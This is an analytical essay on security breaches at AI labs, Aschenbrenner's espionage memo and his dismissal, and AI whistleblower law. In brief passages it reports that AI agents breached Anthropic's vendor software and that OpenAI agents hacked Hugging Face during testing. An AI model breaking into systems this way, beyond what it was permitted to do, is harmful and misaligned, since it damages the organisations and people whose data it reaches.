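In the autumn of 2026, employees of Cathedral Systems got into the internal systems of Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, and they too said they had reached Slack messages about the company's models. Cathedral is a cybersecurity startup founded that year by former staff of the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office. Unlike the intruder of 2023, Cathedral's employees were in a sense invited, because Anthropic pays outside researchers who find flaws in its systems.

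Cathedral's researchers first spent several days trying to break into Anthropic's software directly, and failed. According to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, they then used AI agents to target business software that Anthropic buys from other companies. In less than 12 hours, the agents found a way to access meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages. Inc. Russia reported that Cathedral told Anthropic about this in early October.

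The public heard about it from the Washington Post, which had seen a draft of Cathedral's report and published its story on 26 October. Yildirim (2026) reported the same day, in *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic*, that Anthropic had confirmed the researchers reached a "limited set" of its sales, human resources and IT systems. Anthropic said they had not reached its source code, its model weights or users' conversations with its chatbot, Claude. It also said that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it had cut off access the same day.

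Anthropic said much less about the Slack messages. In a statement carried by NDTV, a spokesperson said the data included business contact information for customers and partners and basic user account records. Cathedral claimed to have reached channels where employees discussed sensitive details of models, and the coverage quotes no response from Anthropic to that claim. Like OpenAI in its 2024 assurance about code repositories, Anthropic named valuable things that the intruders had not reached but didn't say how much its employees' conversations had revealed.

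Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026) and UA.News' *Cathedral startup gained access to Anthropic data in under 12 hours* both report that Anthropic informed federal officials of the intrusion, although neither gives a date. This raises doubts about the reasoning of OpenAI's executives in 2023, because Anthropic informed officials even though it knew the intruders were very unlikely to be foreign spies. They were Americans whose company, Cathedral, has cybersecurity contracts with three federal agencies. Anthropic may have had little choice, since Cathedral's report was circulating in the government, where a senior official said it had raised national security concerns. AI companies were also under far more scrutiny in 2026 than in 2023.

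Anthropic doesn't appear to have announced the intrusion itself in the weeks between Cathedral's report and the Post's story. It had a better reason for delay than any OpenAI has offered, because the flaws were in software that many other companies use. Inc. Russia reported that Anthropic disconnected the affected services until the suppliers confirmed that they had fixed the flaws. An early announcement could have prompted hackers to attack the suppliers' other customers. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to avoid bad news. TRT Haber's *Anthropic 12 saatten kısa bir sürede yapay zeka girişimi tarafından hacklendi* pointed out that the story broke only hours after the company's first filing for a stock-market listing. Once Anthropic is listed, the four-day rule for material incidents will apply to it.

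Anthropic and Cathedral disagree about how serious the intrusion was. Anthropic said that Cathedral had exaggerated the national security implications and broken the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it did inside the systems. Cathedral said that it had kept its access to a minimum. Infobae observed that Cathedral sells security to the US government and that a frightening report is its best advertising. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings at the Post's request. He thought that Cathedral had found something big and that Anthropic could have done much better.

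SB 53 would not have required Anthropic to report any of this to California, because nobody reached the weights or got hurt. The public found out because the intruders stood to gain from publicity. The Hacktron AI researchers who got into OpenAI's systems in July 2026 had a similar incentive, and OpenAI paid them a $6,500 reward. The 2023 intruder had strong reasons to keep quiet, so the public could learn about him only from OpenAI or from someone willing to talk to a reporter.

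## The memo on espionage and its argument

OpenAI's executives believed that a private individual had carried out the break-in of early 2023. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote a security memo that year in which he worried about theft by a foreign government, which would be much more capable. Neither he nor OpenAI seems to have published the memo, so outsiders know it only through a few short descriptions.

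Three people familiar with the matter told Reuters, in a story carried by NDTV, that the memo was titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab" and set out Aschenbrenner's concern that China could infiltrate the company and study its technology. Aschenbrenner told Patel he had concluded in the memo that OpenAI's security was "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or key algorithmic secrets. The New York Times's summary, carried by The Star, mentions "other foreign adversaries" as well as the Chinese government, so the memo probably covered more than China.

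Aschenbrenner first showed the memo to a few colleagues and a couple of OpenAI's leaders, who he says mostly called it helpful. Some weeks later, after a security incident (which incident is disputed), he shared it with a couple of board members. The Times wrote that he sent it to the board of directors, which suggests the whole board. Within days, he says, the company's leaders made it clear they were very unhappy. "Apparently, the board hassled leadership about security," he told Patel. The "apparently" suggests he heard this secondhand, but if it's true, at least some directors took the memo seriously.

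Aschenbrenner hasn't said which directors received the memo. Ilya Sutskever, who led the Superalignment team with Jan Leike, sat on the board until November 2023 and was interested in the memo's subject. Aschenbrenner credits him with recommending *Inside the Aquarium*, a Soviet defector's book about military espionage, but that doesn't show that Sutskever received the memo as a director.

The argument seems to have had four steps:

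1. OpenAI holds secrets worth stealing.
2. Capable states will try to steal them.
3. OpenAI's defences would not stop them.
4. The loss would matter.

The public descriptions of the memo state the third step but give little of the reasoning behind any of the steps. Aschenbrenner explained his reasoning more fully in June 2024, in "Lock Down the Labs", the security chapter of his long essay *Situational Awareness*. Unlike the memo, the chapter came out after OpenAI had fired him, was addressed to the public, and covers American AI companies in general. But he reused the joke in the memo's title, writing that on current trends China's leading labs would turn out to be in San Francisco and London.

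### What a spy would gain

Aschenbrenner writes in Situational Awareness that China would gain little from stealing GPT-4's weights without the recipe behind them, and that weights would become critical only as AI approached human ability. He wanted companies to start protecting weights immediately because he expected the necessary hardware to take years to develop. He thought protecting algorithmic secrets was more urgent, since companies were already working out the methods for much stronger systems.

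He also estimated what those secrets were worth. He put the gains from better algorithms at half an order of magnitude a year, meaning that the computing power needed for a given result falls by a factor of about 3.2 annually. At that rate, a company that kept its methods secret and stayed two years ahead would get as much out of one chip as a rival got out of ten, or out of a hundred if its lead were four years.

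*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report for the research organisation RAND by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), cites a similar rate. It says that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, the computing power needed fell by a factor of about 2.8 each year, 8 over two years and 64 over four.

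Both sets of figures probably exaggerate what a thief would gain. For most of that period companies published their methods, so the rate measures the progress of the whole field, much of which was available to anyone. A thief gains only from methods that a company has kept secret and that researchers in the thief's own country haven't yet found. As Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out, the thief also needs the chips, data and engineers to use those methods, or a buyer who has all three.

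Patel asked in the interview why China couldn't work out the next methods for itself. Aschenbrenner replied with an example from the Second World War. The physicist Enrico Fermi reluctantly agreed not to publish measurements showing that graphite could work in a nuclear reactor. German scientists had nothing to check their own faulty measurement against, and wrongly chose heavy water instead. A secret can therefore be worth more than the time a rival would need to rediscover it, if the rival looks in the wrong place. Patel objected that inventors in different places often have the same idea at about the same time, so nobody would be far ahead. Aschenbrenner answered that he expected a two-year lead if the companies locked down their secrets, and that even six months would matter a great deal.

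The Chinese company DeepSeek's results give Patel's objection some support. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite public reports that two of its models competed with leading American ones on several benchmarks after training with about a tenth of the computing power. Better algorithms explain at least part of this. If DeepSeek's researchers found most of those methods themselves, Chinese companies needed American secrets less than Aschenbrenner supposed. But one of the methods was distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, so the company may have relied partly on other people's work.

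I think the first step holds, but how much the secrets were worth depends on how long China would have taken to discover them without spies, which nobody knows.

### Who has tried

The most direct evidence that a China-linked group has targeted OpenAI is the company's own disclosure. In October 2024 OpenAI said that SweetSpecter, a suspected China-based group, had posed as a ChatGPT user earlier that year and sent customer-support emails to its staff. Fiegerman (2024), in *OpenAI says China-linked group tried to phish its employees*, reports that the attachments contained malware that could have taken screenshots and copied out data. OpenAI said its existing controls stopped the emails before they reached employees' corporate inboxes. China's government has repeatedly denied US allegations that organisations in China carry out cyberattacks.

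This supports the second step of the argument, but it is also slight evidence in favour of OpenAI's defences. The evidence is slight because phishing emails are easy to send and a company can report only the attacks it notices. In an earlier report on protecting model weights, RAND (2024) warned that the most skilled intruders usually go undetected for years. Many national security experts told its researchers that most of the major state attacks they knew of had never become public.

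Situational Awareness quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who said his own assumption was that China was downloading all American AI research and code every night. He cited no evidence for this in the quoted passage, so the quotation does not establish that spies were already inside OpenAI.

The Google case is much better proved, because in January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted the former employee of stealing AI secrets on behalf of China. Police had arrested him in March 2024. According to the indictment, which Situational Awareness quotes, he copied material from Google's source files into the Notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes into PDF files, and uploaded them to another account, which helped him avoid immediate detection.

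Aschenbrenner thought that Google probably had the best security of any AI company, and inferred that stealing from OpenAI would be at least as easy. That's a reasonable guess, though the Google case isn't direct evidence of how well OpenAI monitored its own systems. His worry was realistic at the time, because the thefts took place in 2022 and 2023, before or around the time he wrote the memo. He can't have learned about them from the arrest, which came later.

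The third case, which is unproved, is at OpenAI itself. On 13 October 2026 the Justice Department said federal agents had arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national who was then an OpenAI engineer. Prosecutors accuse him of installing an audio recorder, concealed in toilet paper, in an executive conference room. According to a court filing, he also used an AI tool meant for OpenAI's staff to find internal documents about executives visiting Saudi Arabia and to learn who was most likely to meet Saudi ministers. Reuters reported that he regularly communicated with a member of the Saudi royal family who had tried to hire him for a new AI business in the kingdom. His lawyers did not respond to Reuters.

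If the allegations are true, they support the idea that foreign interests will try to reach OpenAI through its employees. But the allegations concern Saudi Arabia, not China, and the reported searches were for executives' travel and meetings, not for weights or training methods. Aschenbrenner had also warned Patel about authoritarian governments in the Middle East, mainly because he feared they would seize or copy AI systems in data centres on their territory.

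These cases make it hard to argue that nobody would try to obtain OpenAI's weights or algorithmic secrets, but none of them shows that a foreign state obtained them.

### How strong OpenAI's defences were

Whether a company's defences are good enough depends on who is attacking. RAND's 2024 report sorts attacks into five levels according to the people, time, money and access behind them. It also defines five matching security levels. A system at security level 3, for example, can probably stop attacks at level 3 or below.

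| Level | Typical attacker | Roughly equivalent to | Budget for one operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hobbyist | One person with limited expertise, for several days | Up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hacker working alone | One broadly capable person, for several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicate or industrial spies | Ten experienced professionals, for several months | Up to $1 million |
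| 3 | Insider | Someone with much less money and expertise, but with access to sensitive systems | Much less |
| 4 | Leading intelligence agency, in a standard operation | 100 specialists, for a year | Up to $10 million |
| 5 | One of the most capable states, in a top-priority operation | 1,000 specialists, for years | Up to $1 billion |

A lone intruder belongs at level 1 or 2 of RAND's scale, unless he has unusual resources. If OpenAI was right that the man who broke in during early 2023 was a private individual, someone near the bottom of the scale got into its internal messaging and copied details of its technology. The breach is the best public evidence for the memo's claim about algorithmic secrets, but it doesn't establish what level OpenAI had reached, because RAND's definitions require a system to stop most attacks of a given kind, not all of them. OpenAI's account is also awkward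 for the company, because a less capable intruder makes its defences look worse. By all accounts, he never reached the model weights.

RAND says that security level 2 does not cover insiders and that they are among the biggest risks for a system at that level. To reach level 3, which does cover them, a company must reduce the number of people with authorised access to the weights, require those who keep access to work through software that makes copying difficult, and run a programme to detect insider threats.

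State cyber operations fall at level 4 or 5 on RAND's scale. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each run more than 100 level 4 operations a year but reserve level 5 operations for a handful of priorities. In 2024, RAND said that achieving security level 5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. A group of about 40 people from across the industry has since set out to give American AI companies the option of reaching that level within three years, according to *Security*, a talk by one of the group's leaders.

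If Aschenbrenner meant that OpenAI couldn't keep out the best-funded operation China could mount, he was almost certainly right, but he could have said the same of every other AI company. The word "egregiously" suggests that OpenAI was failing at something it could have done. In the essay he names a more achievable standard. He thought a private company could resist ordinary economic espionage if it protected its secrets as well as a secretive hedge fund does, or as well as Google protects customers' data. RAND places industrial espionage organisations at level 3, so he had roughly that standard in mind.

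He also thought in 2024 that the Chinese Communist Party probably hadn't grasped the importance of artificial general intelligence and so wasn't yet making its most extreme efforts. By his own reasoning, the fair standard for OpenAI in 2023 was level 3 or perhaps 4.

No one has published an assessment of whether OpenAI passed it, but the available evidence suggests that it protected its secrets poorly. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat compartmentalisation, giving people only the information they need for their work, as the central principle of protecting secrets. OpenAI did close to the opposite, according to Reuters' sources, keeping most of its code in one repository and much of its research documentation on Slack and GitHub. In fairness to OpenAI, RAND had published neither report in 2023, and compartmentalisation will always hinder a company that wants its researchers to share ideas.

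The evidence about the weights is much thinner, and most of it comes from William Saunders. Aschenbrenner's essay adds little, because its complaints about missing background checks and conversations at San Francisco parties are about the leading companies as a group.

### How much a theft would matter

Aschenbrenner's case for the fourth step depends on AI that did not exist in 2023. He worried most that China would steal a system that could do AI research by itself, just before such systems began rapidly improving one another. The theft would erase any American lead. He thought a lead of one or two years would leave time to make powerful AI safe, but a lead of only one or two months would force both countries to race without precautions.

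His argument therefore depends partly on when general intelligence arrives. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objected that the essay's claim of imminent general intelligence rests on assumptions that need more scrutiny. If such systems are further away, OpenAI has longer to improve its security, and more of what a spy took in 2023 will be obsolete before it can do much damage. The argument would still apply, though, because a company that needs years to build good defences has to start years before it needs them.

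Daniela Amodei's reassurance in 2024 about the theft of Anthropic's technology partly matched Aschenbrenner's view, since he also thought that a theft of GPT-4's weights wouldn't matter much. They disagreed about the risk that stolen technology might do harm later on, which she called "really speculative" and he considered the main reason to act.

Her reassurance no longer applies to the leading models of 2026. In July of that year, the Hacktron AI researchers used a model from Amodei's company to break into OpenAI employees' accounts and reach OpenAI's main code repository. That summer, OpenAI agents hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face, during testing. Someone who stole the weights of a model like these would have a capable hacking tool that no company could monitor or cut off.

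Aschenbrenner was therefore right that losing weights would become more dangerous, but this doesn't show that losing notes on GPT-4 was dangerous in 2023. The Hacktron case also suggests that people can do some of the same damage without stealing anything, since the researchers presumably used the Anthropic model as customers.

In June 2024 he predicted that American companies would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months, a period that ended in June 2026. The convictions and charges made public so far don't confirm this for OpenAI. But a successful spy would have left little trace, so the lack of a known case isn't strong evidence that he was wrong.

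Even if all four steps are right, they don't establish how much OpenAI should have given up for better security. Aschenbrenner writes in the essay that a company might lose ground to its competitors if security slowed its research by 10 percent, but that the country would gain if every company accepted the delay. He argues that keeping 90 percent of the progress as a national advantage is better than keeping none of it. That comparison assumes that spies would take everything without the extra security and nothing with it. In reality, they would take some of the research either way but less with the extra security, and the value of that reduction is much harder to estimate.

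### The HR warning

Aschenbrenner says that OpenAI's HR department gave him an official warning for sharing the memo with the board, and that the company later cited this warning when it fired him. By his account, the HR person also told him that worrying about CCP espionage was racist and unconstructive. He admitted to Patel that he probably hadn't been at his most diplomatic.

The warning was about whom he showed the memo to, and the alleged remark was about what it said, so OpenAI could have been wrong about one complaint and right about the other.

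Aschenbrenner is the only known source for the remark. OpenAI did not respond when Transformer asked for comment on his account in June 2024. A month later its spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, told the Times that the company appreciated the concerns he had raised but disagreed with many of his later claims about its work. She did not mention the remark, and OpenAI does not appear to have publicly confirmed or denied it since. Its silence is weak evidence either way, because companies rarely discuss what their HR staff say in private.

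If the HR person said what he reports, it was a bad answer to the memo. Worrying about a government's spies is not the same as judging an ethnic group, and the Google verdict shows the worry had a basis. But he was summarising a conversation from months earlier, and the HR person may have objected to something more specific, such as a passage about Chinese colleagues. We can't tell whether the memo contained one without its text.

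The alleged remark is close to a serious concern. Aschenbrenner told Patel that China threatens people's families to make them cooperate. If so, employees with relatives in China are more exposed to pressure through no fault of their own, and a manager who takes espionage seriously could easily start to distrust all of them, though hardly any would be spies. That would affect many people, since the Times reported that, by some measures, China produces almost half of the world's top AI researchers.

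Under federal and California law, OpenAI can't bar people from working there because of their nationality, the Times reported. Policy researchers have said that keeping foreign talent out of American projects could significantly slow progress in AI. Matt Knight, then OpenAI's head of security, told the paper, "We need the best and brightest minds working on this technology." He added that this "comes with some risks" that the company needed to figure out.

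Aschenbrenner's proposal that researchers at the most advanced projects hold security clearances runs into this problem, because the US government generally gives clearances only to citizens. Federal employment law makes an exception for jobs that require a clearance on national security grounds, but a private company can't create that requirement by itself. OpenAI therefore could not have adopted this part of his plan in 2023 without the government's involvement.

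OpenAI could have done a lot to guard against espionage without asking where anyone was born. Aschenbrenner estimated that only dozens of people at a company need to know the key details of a given breakthrough, and RAND's measures against insiders restrict and monitor everyone's access. Such rules are fairer to Chinese employees and provide better security. If the charges against Alfozan are true, a company that watched only its Chinese staff would have missed him.

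## Why Aschenbrenner was dismissed: leak or retaliation

When OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024, it told employees that he had leaked information. By his account, the supposed leak was the brainstorming document he had shared with outside researchers, not the security memo he had taken to board members, for which he had already received a formal warning.

The leak and the memo to the board are easy to confuse. In the interview, Patel spoke of OpenAI treating the message to the board "as part of the leak", and Aschenbrenner corrected him. Goldman overstated Aschenbrenner's claim by writing that he had argued the memo was "the real reason" for his dismissal. Aschenbrenner told Patel it was "a major reason", because without it he would have received only a warning for the leak.

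OpenAI accused Aschenbrenner of a leak, and he admits that he sent the document. They disagree about whether sending it was an offence, and about whether he would have kept his job if he had never written the memo. If he would have, OpenAI retaliated against him in the ordinary sense of the word, because it punished him partly for raising a concern.

### The document OpenAI called a leak

The first reports gave almost no detail. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*, which summarised a story in The Information, reported that OpenAI had fired Aschenbrenner and a second researcher, Pavel Izmailov, after an internal investigation. It was not clear what either man had allegedly leaked. Everything more specific comes from Aschenbrenner, who told Patel that he and others had pushed the company to say what the leak was, and that it named only the brainstorming document.

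Aschenbrenner said that OpenAI staff routinely shared safety ideas with outside researchers and that the document contained his own ideas. He said he had checked it for anything sensitive and removed a reference to a future computing cluster. The outside copy still had a link to some internal slides, but he said the link did not work for recipients.

When he asked which part was confidential, the company pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027–2028 and not setting timelines for preparedness. He answered that OpenAI had publicly given itself four years when it announced the Superalignment team in July 2023, which runs to the middle of 2027, and that Sam Altman said similar things in public all the time. (Transformer traced the four years to a "Preparedness document" instead. That is probably a slip, since OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, after Aschenbrenner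 had written his own text.)

This defence is good but incomplete. OpenAI's public goal was to solve a research problem within four years. A competitor would learn slightly more from a sentence about when the company was planning for AGI, because that concerns what OpenAI expected to build. He also doesn't address the words about not setting timelines for preparedness, which may have described a gap in the company's internal planning. By his description the sentence gave away little, but outsiders can't judge that without seeing it.

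The redaction only partly helps Aschenbrenner's case. He removed the most obviously sensitive item before sharing the document outside the company, which suggests he wasn't trying to hand over secrets. But it also means he knew the internal version contained confidential material and decided for himself what could be shared. If OpenAI's rules required someone else's approval, he broke them even if the result was harmless. He doesn't claim to have had approval, only that sharing of this kind was "totally normal", and nobody seems to have published the rules that applied in 2023.

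OpenAI made other allegations, which are public only because Aschenbrenner disclosed them. The company told him he had been unforthcoming during the investigation because he did not at first remember who had received the document. He said he had spent one day on it more than six months earlier and had shared it openly from his OpenAI email account. The company also objected to how he engaged on policy. It cited his conversations with outside researchers, including someone at a think tank, about his view that AGI would become a government project. It also cited a private message he had sent a colleague on the subject months before.

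### Whether both accounts can be true

Aschenbrenner says the people who fired him told him this was "a firing and not a warning" because of the security memo. When Patel asked what that meant, Aschenbrenner said it was because of the warning he had received over the memo. OpenAI's spokesperson said the concerns he raised "did not lead to his separation". These statements may conflict, or they may describe different parts of the process: how the inquiry started, what offence it found, or how OpenAI chose the penalty.

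No one has said publicly why the inquiry started. Aschenbrenner says it began for him with a chat with a lawyer that "quickly turned adversarial". The lawyer asked about his views on AI progress, how much security AGI needed and whether the government should be involved. The lawyer also asked whether Aschenbrenner and his team were loyal to the company, and what he had been doing when the board removed Altman in November 2023. Investigators then talked to some of his colleagues and searched his digital files, and he says they found the leak only then. If so, that leak cannot have prompted the inquiry.

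The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI #8*, plausibly took the questions as a sign that OpenAI saw any raising of concerns as a threat. But OpenAI fired Izmailov for alleged leaking at about the same time, which suggests a wider search for leakers, and a lawyer looking for leakers might well ask about loyalty. The question about security for AGI shows some interest in the memo's subject, but it was one of several. Aschenbrenner had given managers other reasons to distrust him by refusing to sign the staff letter during the November crisis and questioning whether OpenAI should build infrastructure with authoritarian governments.

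It is easier to judge whether Aschenbrenner committed an offence by sharing the brainstorming document. OpenAI called it a leak, and whether it was one does not depend on the memo. The memo is most relevant to judging the penalty.

| | Same leak, no memo | Same memo, no leak |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the inquiry | Likely if OpenAI was hunting for leakers in general; doubtful if it was investigating him in particular | The same inquiry could have started, since he says investigators found the leak only later |
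| Offence found | The brainstorming document | Nothing as serious; only the complaint about policy conversations would remain |
| Penalty | A warning, by Aschenbrenner's account; dismissal, if OpenAI's denial covers the penalty | Probably no dismissal in April 2024, since OpenAI had already dealt with the memo by warning him |

On these facts, OpenAI probably would not have fired Aschenbrenner when it did without the leak. It had known about the memo for months and had kept him on. He told Patel that he had been promoted a few months before his dismissal, with warm praise from Ilya Sutskever. He did not say whether the promotion came after the HR warning. If it did, the memo had not ruined his standing with everyone. But Sutskever lost much of his influence after November, so his praise is weak evidence of what Altman's managers thought.

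It is harder to say whether OpenAI would have fired Aschenbrenner for the leak alone, without the memo. The best comparison is Izmailov, whom OpenAI also fired. No source connects him with a memo to the board, so the company was apparently willing to dismiss a researcher just for a leak. But he may have leaked something much more serious than Aschenbrenner's line about planning dates, in which case his dismissal would be almost irrelevant here. If his leak was about as minor, it would be strong evidence for OpenAI's account.

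Both statements can be literally true if one reads OpenAI's narrowly. A driver with points on his licence may lose it for a speeding offence that would have brought another driver only a fine. Someone could truthfully say that the earlier offence did not lead to the ban, in the sense that he was banned for speeding. OpenAI's denial was also about the concerns Aschenbrenner raised, while he was talking about the warning he got for how he raised them. A manager could have no objection to the concerns and still count the warning as a prior offence.

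That reading is strained, however, because most people would take "did not lead to his separation" to mean that he would have lost his job anyway, and in that sense the two statements contradict each other. Even if it were correct, it would be a poor defence. If he was right to take the memo to the directors, who oversaw OpenAI's managers, OpenAI should never have warned him or later held the warning against him.

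### How far to believe each side

Aschenbrenner's account includes details that reflect badly on him. He admitted that he had not been at his most diplomatic and had probably been annoying about security, and that OpenAI had accused him of more than the leak. Others remembered him the same way. A current OpenAI researcher told Goldman that he was "never afraid to be astringent at meetings" and annoyed senior people to an alarming degree. This makes his account more credible, but it also suggests a more ordinary explanation, that managers found him difficult and used the leak as an opportunity to get rid of him. He told Patel it would have been reasonable for OpenAI to part with him openly over their disagreements.

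His refusal of the equity is real evidence of sincerity if it happened as he says, since few people turn down close to a million dollars to keep the right to talk. The offer was somewhat different from the non-disparagement agreements, or promises never to criticise the company, that caused a scandal at OpenAI that spring. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo, another OpenAI researcher, risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign. OpenAI backed down after the press coverage. Aschenbrenner had not reached his vesting date, so OpenAI was offering him equity he had not yet earned. That looks more like ordinary severance, which he himself said might be a different matter.

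Severance agreements usually require the employee to give up legal claims. If this one did, Aschenbrenner kept his rights to sue and to speak by not signing it.

By the time Aschenbrenner told his story, he had something to gain from it, because investors in his new fund might be more impressed by a man fired for warning about spies than by one fired for carelessness with a document. Goldman reports that some former colleagues suspected he had begun preparing the essay and the fund while still at OpenAI, because he launched them so soon after leaving. He later acquired a stake in the success of Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival. Báo Mới's *Bức thư gây chấn động từ nhân viên cũ OpenAI*, relaying the Wall Street Journal, reported in November 2026 that Anthropic had once been his fund's largest private investment and that his wife was chief of staff to Anthropic's chief executive. These ties are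 a reason for caution about what he says of OpenAI now, but much less so about the account he gave in June 2024.

The most damaging claim about Aschenbrenner is that at a holiday party he told Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, how many of the specialised chips called GPUs OpenAI had. Several researchers told Goldman this, and two people said they had overheard it. If Aschenbrenner was still an employee, this must have been around December 2023. Both he and Wang denied the exchange through spokespeople, and Aschenbrenner's representative called the account "entirely false".

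Goldman also reports that the alleged remark had nothing to do with Aschenbrenner's dismissal, so it can't have been the leak that OpenAI meant. If he did make the remark, he was more careless with secrets than he told Patel, and OpenAI's general distrust of him would be more reasonable. It would also be odd for him to reveal the size of the current cluster at a party after removing mention of a future one from a document. But only two unnamed witnesses support the claim, and the two named men who dispute it both had reasons to deny it.

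OpenAI has reasons to deny retaliation, since an admission would invite a lawsuit and frighten its staff. Beyond its brief denial, it has not publicly said which document it meant, what in it was confidential or who decided to dismiss Aschenbrenner. OpenAI may have had more to say, but it has given no detailed version of the leak to compare with his. Goldman's account of the dismissal does not include another version either, though she talked to more than a dozen people who knew him or his work, including critics from OpenAI.

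It seems more likely than not that the HR warning contributed to Aschenbrenner's dismissal. His account is specific, and OpenAI answered it with one general sentence. It is much less clear that the warning was decisive, because by then managers had plenty of other grievances against him, some unrelated to security.

### What California law protects

California's main whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, forbids employers to retaliate against employees who report suspected lawbreaking. It covers reports to the government, and also reports to anyone at the company who has authority over the employee or the power to investigate or correct the problem, which would normally include the company's directors.

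Section 1102.6 deals with employers who had more than one motive. The employee must first show that his report was probably a contributing factor in the dismissal, though not necessarily the main one. The employer must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a considerably higher standard, that it would have fired him anyway for legitimate and independent reasons. In 2022 the California Supreme Court confirmed in Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes that employees using this statute need not also prove that the employer's stated reason was a pretext.

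That test would favor Aschenbrenner. If a court believed that OpenAI's representatives told him the memo was why he got "a firing and not a warning", he would have shown a contributing factor. OpenAI would then have to prove that it would have fired him for the same leak if he had never written the memo. It could point to Izmailov, to the claim that Aschenbrenner had been unforthcoming, and to whatever its policies said about outside sharing. But it would struggle to meet the higher standard of proof with those alone if its representatives had said the opposite at the time.

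He would probably lose before the court got that far. The statute protects an employee who has reasonable cause to believe he is reporting a violation of a law or regulation, and in 2023 no general US law required a private company to protect its model weights or research notes from foreign spies. Trade secret law lets a company sue a thief only if it took reasonable precautions, but failing to take them is not illegal. So a memo could be correct about OpenAI's poor security and still not report anything illegal.

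His lawyers could look for a law that the poor security broke. California requires businesses to take reasonable care of certain personal information, and it can be illegal to mislead investors or customers about security. The known descriptions of the memo mention neither issue. He would only need to prove that he reasonably believed there was a violation, so the memo's full text could affect his case.

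None of the coverage of his dismissal mentions a lawsuit or a complaint to a state agency, and he told Patel that OpenAI had "no obligation to keep me on staff". He may have brought a claim in private arbitration without the public knowing. Employees generally have three years to sue for damages under section 1102.5, so he could in principle still sue until about April 2027.

### "A Right to Warn" and the newer laws

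Thirteen current and former employees of AI companies complained about the gap in the law, among other things, in "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", an open letter published on 4 June 2024, the same day as Aschenbrenner's interview. William Saunders and Kokotajlo both signed it. Sayidali and colleagues explain that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help the signatories because the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

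Engadget's *AI workers demand stronger whistleblower protections in open letter* lists the four commitments the workers wanted from AI companies. Companies would stop using agreements that prevent staff from criticising them over risks, set up an anonymous way to raise concerns, support open criticism, and not retaliate against employees who speak out. According to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024), the last commitment covered only people who publicly share confidential information about risks "after other processes have failed".

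These principles would have helped Aschenbrenner with the memo, which he took to the directors without going outside the company. They would have helped less with the brainstorming document, because he shared it to get feedback and there is no sign that he had first tried and failed to raise the same points internally.

In response to the letter, OpenAI said it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a Safety and Security Committee that included board members. VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety, call for right to warn* reported that OpenAI had announced the committee only a week before the letter. This was after Aschenbrenner's dismissal, so the committee could not have received his memo.

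California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, has filled part of the gap. Besides its rules on reporting incidents, it protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53, to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or people with authority inside the company. The law uses the same two-step test for mixed motives. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and regularly tell their directors what comes through it.

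A memo about spies stealing GPT-4 would probably not have met the first condition, because the harm was too remote. The second is more likely to cover a similar report today. SB 53 makes the largest developers publish and follow safeguards for model weights, so an employee who tells a director that the company is ignoring those safeguards is now reporting a violation of law. But the act would still not cover the half of Aschenbrenner's memo about algorithmic secrets. A Superalignment researcher also might not count as a protected employee, since managing OpenAI's security was not his job.

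Three Republican and three Democratic US senators have proposed a bill that fits his case much more closely, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). It would protect people who report an "AI security vulnerability", which, according to Legisletter's summary, *S. 1792*, means a security lapse that could let someone, including a foreign entity, steal or acquire advanced AI. The memo was about almost exactly that. Employees could take such a warning to Congress, the Justice Department or their own boss, and those who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back with double back pay. Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* notes that they would have to act in good faith but would not have to prove that anyone had broken a law.

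Under this bill, Aschenbrenner could have claimed retaliation even though weak security is legal. But the bill would not give employees a right to send internal documents to outside researchers. OpenAI could still have cited the leak as its reason for firing him, and a court would have had to decide whether the company would have fired him without the memo.

Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reported on 5 November that the bill was still pending, and that Senator Chuck Grassley had tried in late September to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September.

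### The dismissals of 2026

OpenAI had a very similar dispute in the autumn of 2026, when it fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal story in the Hindustan Times, gives the fullest account. This time the trigger for the inquiry is known. On 1 September The Information published an article about the design of OpenAI's new model, Astra, and the company looked for the source. Investigators asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had used disappearing messages to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. OpenAI fired all three a week later.

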